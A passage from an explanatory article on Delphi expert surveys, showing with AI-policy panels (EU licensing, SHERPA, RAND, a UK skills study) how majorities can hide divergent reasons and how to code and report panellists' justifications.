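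Few published studies come close to these standards. *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology*, a review of 86 studies on ear, nose and throat medicine, found that only three had good completeness of methods reporting by DELPHISTAR's criteria. Most of the studies presumably predate the 2024 guideline, but readers already needed some of the missing details, such as how the organisers chose the panel and when they decided to stop.

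The most useful result to publish for each statement is the number of people who gave each answer, which fits in one table row for the statement on computing power.

| Invited | Answered | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Midpoint | Agree | Strongly agree | No judgment | Times rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 203 | 19 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 | Not offered | Once |

Unlike many Delphi teams, Ojanen and colleagues published enough detail for readers who distrust the organisers' consensus rule to apply their own.

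## Reading the reasons behind a majority

Ojanen and colleagues counted 11 people who wanted the EU to regulate computing power, but the counts don't show whether they wanted it for the same purpose. A policy can have majority support even though no single reason for it does. Whoever drafts the law then has to choose a purpose, and may lose most of the policy's supporters as a result.

### Nine supporters with three aims

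Suppose 12 panellists rate the statement that the EU should license the largest AI training runs. Nine agree, which is enough for consensus under a 75% threshold. Three of the nine want to keep dangerous models off the market, another three want to stop a few companies from controlling most of the computing power, and the last three want someone to be accountable when a model causes harm.

Each aim has the support of three of the 12 panellists, or 25%. If every supporter cares about only one aim, this is what happens when the statement becomes a more specific law:

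| What a company must do to get a licence | Supporters who remain | Agreement share |
|---|---|---|
| Pass safety tests | 3 | 25% |
| Rent spare computing power to smaller rivals | 3 | 25% |
| Name an executive who is liable for harm | 3 | 25% |
| All of these | Up to 9 | Up to 75% |

The combined law keeps all nine votes only if nobody objects to the conditions the others want. For example, a panellist worried about safety may think that renting computing power to more companies spreads the danger, and vote against the whole law.

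Most real panellists have more than one reason, so the losses would usually be smaller. If three of the nine supporters held each of the three possible pairs of aims, and all nine would accept a law that served either of their aims, any single-purpose law would keep six supporters, or 50% of the panel. Organisers can find out how much support depends on an aim by asking, for example, "Would you still want licences if they did nothing for competition?"

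### Majorities for the premises but not for the conclusion

Conversely, a panel can accept every premise of an argument for a policy and still reject the policy. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit analysed this problem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), after legal scholars had noticed it in courts with several judges.

Suppose nine experts think licences make sense only if the largest training runs create serious risks and a licensing authority could tell which models are dangerous.

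| Experts | Serious risks? | Could an authority tell? | License? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Votes in favour** | **6 of 9** | **6 of 9** | **3 of 9** |

Every expert is consistent, but the majority positions contradict one another. Organisers will report support for licences if they ask only about the premises and draw the conclusion themselves, but opposition if they ask only about licences.

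List and Pettit proved that any voting rule that meets three conditions will give some panels contradictory or incomplete group judgments. The rule must allow every consistent combination of individual views, give all panellists equal weight, and decide each proposition in the same way, using only the answers to that proposition.

A high consensus threshold offers some protection against a panel accepting every premise but rejecting the policy that follows from them. If at least 75% of a panel accept each of two premises, at least 50% accept both, so there can't be a 75% consensus against the policy, though there may not be one in favour either. With three premises, the contradiction can still occur. In a panel of 20, a different five people might reject each premise, so that 15 accept each one but only five accept all three. The panel would then have a 75% consensus for every premise and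 a 75% consensus against the policy.

The remedy is to ask about both the premises and the policy, and to publish how many people gave each combination of answers. A regulator who has to justify a decision in court may care most about the premises. A minister looking for allies needs to know how many people accept the policy.

### Uncertainty about effects or a difference of interests

When panellists disagree about an option, Turoff wanted organisers to ask whether the disagreement came from uncertainty about its consequences or from differing self-interest. The answer affects what a decision-maker can do about it. If panellists are unsure how long licences would delay new models, more research or a trial period may resolve the uncertainty. Neither will persuade a company that already knows it would lose money, though an exemption or compensation might.

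A conditional question can help tell the two apart. Organisers might ask opponents whether they would support licences if a study showed that the delay would be less than a month. Those who say yes were probably worried about the delay. The others may have an interest at stake, or they may believe that governments should not license research. Turoff's question doesn't cover such differences of principle, so organisers should add them as a third possibility.

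Panellists aren't always aware of their own motives. In Linstone and Turoff, Turoff suggests that uncovering these motives could require methods such as multidimensional scaling, which can map panellists so that those with similar ratings are close together. If all the chip makers end up in one corner, whatever reasons they wrote down, their interests may explain their ratings. But they also share technical knowledge that the other panellists lack, and the map can't show whether their interests or their knowledge matters more.

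Turoff also describes a third round in which organisers present the options in order of desirability and the arguments under each option in order of importance. They point out where the votes are polarised, spread evenly or skewed to one side. Panellists can then see, for instance, that the panel's favourite option depends on an argument that half of them reject.

### Asking for reasons and coding them

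Organisers should ask for a reason from everyone who gives a rating, including those who agree with the majority. "What is the main thing licences would achieve or prevent?" will produce more useful answers than "Any comments?" Asking what would change the panellist's mind also helps.

To count the reasons, the team has to code the free-text answers, which means sorting them into categories. One team member reads a sample of comments and drafts the categories, each with a definition and an example. "Safety" might include comments about models that help people build weapons but exclude comments about ordinary fraud. The team then codes all the comments, giving a comment more than one code if it contains more than one reason.

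Organisers should count how many people give each reason, so that someone who brings up safety five times counts once. They should report these counts separately for supporters and opponents, along with the number who gave no reason. Even then, a panellist who wrote about safety but not competition hasn't necessarily rejected the argument about competition, and may just have stopped writing. The codes are therefore best used to list reasons for the next round, in which everyone rates every reason.

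A second person should code the same comments without seeing the first person's codes. The usual measure of how well they match is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people code 50 comments for whether each mentions safety and whether each mentions the danger that companies will gain influence over their regulator.

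| Category | Both say yes | Both say no | Only one says yes | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 20 | 20 | 10 (6 and 4) | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Influence over the regulator | 1 | 45 | 4 (2 and 2) | 92% | 89% | 0.29 |

For safety, one coder says yes to 26 comments (52%) and the other to 24 (48%). If they had assigned the category at random at these rates, they would have agreed on about 50% of the comments (0.52 × 0.48 + 0.48 × 0.52). Their observed agreement is higher for the second category, mainly because both rarely use it. Of the five comments that at least one coder put in that category, both coders put only one there. Rare objections can matter a great deal in a policy Delphi, and overall agreement can be high even if the coders don't code these objections reliably.

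Disagreements between coders are often more useful than the kappa. One coder may read "small labs would never get a licence" as a point about competition, and the other as a complaint about bureaucracy. They can then tighten the definitions or ask the panellist to clarify. But both coders can make the same mistake. Two coders from the same AI safety organisation might both assume that "oversight" refers to safety when the panellist meant accountability. Coders also need to know the subject, because busy experts write in shorthand.

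Language models can code hundreds of comments in minutes, and may apply a definition more consistently than a tired person would, but using them to write summaries is riskier. A summary of why the panel in the first example supported licences might read "panellists wanted to improve safety, competition and accountability". The panel as a whole gave these reasons, but no member gave all three, so the summary makes three separate minorities look like one coalition. A model can also leave out an objection that only one person raised, or add a familiar argument that nobody made, for example by changing "This would take too long" to "licensing would stifle innovation".

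Organisers can reduce these risks by having the model code one comment at a time and quote the words that justify each code. An ordinary program can then count the codes. A person should code a random sample without seeing the model's answers, and panellists should be able to check whether the summary includes their reasons. Running the same model again is a poor substitute for a second coder because it is likely to repeat the same misreading.

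### An AI ethics panel that couldn't set priorities

Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, describe a Delphi survey that was part of SHERPA, an EU-funded research project, and set out to identify the most pressing ethical problems of AI and the measures that should come first. The organisers invited 231 experts and ran three rounds between October 2019 and October 2020, which yielded 41, 26 and 43 usable responses. The survey predates both ChatGPT and the AI Act, so the panel's priorities are now mostly of historical interest, but how the organisers arrived at them is still instructive.

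The first round used open questions. One team member analysed the answers and others reviewed the results, which is a weaker check than independent coding because reviewers start from the first person's categories. *Delphi Study Report* (Santiago, Stahl and colleagues, 2020), the project's longer account, lists regulation as the most common proposal, with 13 mentions in 34 responses. But each of these respondents proposed something different, such as a law on transparent AI or recognition of a right to work, so the count shows that the category was popular without showing that any particular law had more than one supporter.

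In the second round, panellists rated 52 measures from 1 to 5 for desirability, feasibility and probability. The organisers averaged the three ratings into an overall score, and none of the 18 regulatory measures reached the top 15. This ranking alone does not show that the experts had turned against regulation, because a measure they considered desirable could still rank low if they rated it poorly for feasibility or probability.

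The separate ratings for desirability, feasibility and probability suggest a more complicated explanation. Four regulatory measures scored at least 4 for desirability, but none scored that high for feasibility or probability. Better enforcement of existing international human rights law was the most desirable of the 18, yet it did not make the top five regulatory measures overall. Averaging the ratings put a new national advisory body third overall, although it ranked only 13th for desirability, because panellists considered it the most feasible and the most probable.

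Politics can't be the whole explanation, because panellists rated technical measures as more desirable on average than regulatory ones. They also rated measures of all kinds as more desirable than probable (averages of 3.99 and 3.21). The organisers would have needed panellists' reasons to find out what they disliked about particular laws. Each list ended with an optional comment box, but nobody used the one for regulatory measures. Panellists left two comments on the list of ethical issues and three on the list of technical measures.

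The third round offered only the 15 measures with the highest overall scores, so panellists could no longer choose a regulatory measure. They picked up to three each, for a total of 117 choices. The most popular were methods for testing AI systems, followed by guidelines and toolkits, and dialogue with stakeholders. This time, the organisers asked panellists why each measure they chose was important, how it should be implemented and by whom, and what would show that it had worked.

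The answers showed that the panel had agreed on little. Panellists who chose testing differed on who should do it, naming "global experts", "Europe", industry or an "AI coalition". Some would have judged its success by the number of applications, and others by reports or standardisation.

Stahl and colleagues had hoped for a consensus and were surprised not to find one. They conclude that the debate on AI ethics needs a new framing that treats AI as a set of interacting systems instead of a technology with a list of separate problems. The survey's design may also explain part of the result. When people pick three measures from a list of 15, their choices will scatter unless a few measures are much more popular than the rest. At least 17 of the 43 people in the last round had not given a usable response in the second round, so they had no earlier ratings to reconsider.

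SHERPA went on to recommend stronger EU regulation and an EU agency for AI. Santiago and colleagues say that this recommendation differs from the panel's priorities and comes from the project's other research. Without that note, readers might have attributed it to the experts.

The low probability ratings are also out of date. One of the 18 regulatory measures was a binding framework convention, and in 2024 the Council of Europe opened such a convention on AI for signature. The EU adopted the AI Act the same year.

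### RAND's panel on catastrophic harms

The RAND Corporation, where the Delphi method began, recently used it to study laws and policies against AI catastrophes. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) report the views of 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy. The harms included cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. In three online rounds in January and February 2025, the panel evaluated 11 categories of measures that might give people an incentive to make such harms less likely.

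The experts weren't very optimistic about any of the categories, and rated most as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. The two most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising included mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. By the last round, they had become more sceptical that most categories were feasible.

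A low rating for mandatory audits could mean several things. These comments are invented:

| Comment on mandatory audits | What the panellist doubts | What might change the rating |
|---|---|---|
| "Congress will never pass this." | The politics | An election |
| "Nobody knows how to audit for loss of control." | The technical feasibility | Better tests |
| "Companies will pick friendly auditors." | The design | Auditors whom the government assigns |
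| "Only the biggest companies could afford it." | The merit | Public funding, or perhaps nothing |

On feasibility scales like Turoff's, the first two comments produce the same low rating. If the organisers then combine feasibility with desirability to decide which measures are "promising", someone who strongly wants mandatory audits may rate them as low as someone who considers them useless.

The summary by Romanosky and colleagues suggests that the panel doubted both the merit and the political prospects of most measures. If panellists had thought most measures excellent but politically hopeless, their desirability ratings should have been high, not uncertain. For the mandatory measures, however, the forecast of federal inaction and the growing doubts about feasibility suggest that politics was a large part of the explanation.

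A third-party digest, ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), differs from RAND's own account on two points. It reports that there were 16 experts and that they rated nearly all the categories as desirable. RAND's account is the better authority on both points. An average slightly above the midpoint might explain the second discrepancy, since one writer could call it "desirable" and another "uncertain". But a reader who saw only the digest would conclude that the experts liked the measures and saw politics as the obstacle.

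The timing also makes the growing pessimism harder to interpret. President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI the same day. Panellists who lowered their feasibility ratings between January and February may have been responding to the news rather than to one another's arguments. Organisers running a survey during a change of government should ask panellists who revise a rating whether outside events influenced them.

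Feasibility ratings can also go out of date within months. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. This fits the conclusion by Romanosky and colleagues that progress may depend on the states and on voluntary measures. But SB 53 is binding, so it would have been too broad to read their results as showing that mandatory measures are infeasible, even though the law is much milder than compulsory audits. The forecast about Washington has held so far, but it covers five to ten years and less than two have passed.

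The usefulness of a feasibility rating depends on who reads it. A foundation deciding which campaign to fund should care whether Congress is likely to pass a law. A member of Congress learns much less from the rating, because it is partly a guess about how members will vote. If members reject mandatory audits because experts called them infeasible, the experts' prediction will have come true because they made it. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that the states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. Low odds of federal action are part of that argument, but they can't show whether a particular state law would be good.

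A headline such as "Experts reject mandatory AI safety rules" would therefore mislead. A fairer one would be "US experts doubted in early 2025 that Washington would act on AI catastrophes, and saw more promise in voluntary standards and rewards for disclosing risks". Though long, it includes the date and separates the forecast from the preference. The text below it should give the desirability and feasibility ratings separately, since readers who want to know whether mandatory audits are a good idea need the desirability rating.

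### The UK government's study of AI skills

Some organisers collect the reasons first and the ratings afterwards. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth, 2026) describes how the research company Ipsos did this when it studied, for the British government, how AI would change the skills people need. Starting in February 2024, Ipsos held 22 hour-long interviews with specialists from technology companies, universities, trade unions and other organisations. It drew up a list of issues from the interviews and sent the experts a survey, which 18 of them answered that April and May. The survey asked how urgently each issue needed policy intervention and how likely various developments were over the next ten years. An appendix presents the raw results in two charts.

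The study is presented as a Delphi, but the experts rated the issues only once, so the ratings are poll results. The interviews contain plenty of reasons, but the published survey questions include no request for them, so readers can't connect the reasons to the ratings. Two experts could both rate an issue "very urgent" even if one wants school lessons and the other wants a new law.

That kind of split did appear in the interviews. Experts favoured transparency about the use of AI but disagreed on how to achieve it. Some thought the public should learn to recognise AI-generated content. Others wanted regulation requiring disclosure, and one expert saw "zero importance" in teaching people to spot something that would soon be impossible to spot. Another comment was that a disclosure label is lost as soon as somebody copies the file. A government that acted on the agreement about transparency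 would still have to choose between teaching people to recognise AI-generated content and requiring disclosure by law.

Clemence and colleagues mostly describe support in words such as "some experts" or "experts agreed", without numbers, so the summary can easily overstate how many experts held a view. In the body of the report, one expert argues that free AI tools could level the playing field, while the general worry is that AI will widen the digital divide. In the summary of findings, "experts" as a group highlight this advantage. The summary has some basis, since others in the interviews wanted AI tools to stay open-source, but a count for each reason would have shown readers how many people held each view.

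### Whether agreement needs shared reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein would not object to nine supporters having three different aims. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he argued that people with deep disagreements can live together under law because they can often agree on what to do in a particular case without agreeing on why. People may want to protect an endangered species out of duty to nature, to keep an ecosystem stable, or because it might yield a medicine, and they might never protect it if they first had to agree on the reason.

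Support for a policy can also be more stable when its supporters have different reasons for it. If research shows that licences do little for safety, six of the nine supporters still have their original reasons, whereas the policy would have lost all nine if they had cared only about safety.

The opposing view is that such agreements fail when somebody has to carry them out. Laws leave many decisions to the officials who implement them, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to have consequences well beyond the state. Suppose the EU adopts licences, and a company with an excellent safety record applies to use half of Europe's computing power for one training run. Supporters who care about safety would grant the licence. Those who care about competition would refuse it, and those who care about accountability would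 first ask which executive had signed the application. Listing all three aims in the statute wouldn't settle which one the official should put first.

Which view is right depends largely on how much the policy leaves open. A ban on letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons needs little interpretation, so it matters little if its supporters want it for different reasons, but a licensing scheme needs constant interpretation. Sunstein distinguished agreement on particular outcomes from agreement on an abstract principle whose application is still disputed. His defence of the first kind doesn't apply to the British experts' support for transparency or the SHERPA panel's preference for testing, because both were agreements of the second kind.

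Organisers can find out which kind of majority they have by giving the panel a few difficult cases, such as the company that wants half of Europe's computing power. If nearly all the supporters reach the same decision for different reasons, a minister can probably act without settling which reasons are right. If they split three ways on the decision, they agree that licences should exist but disagree about who should get one.
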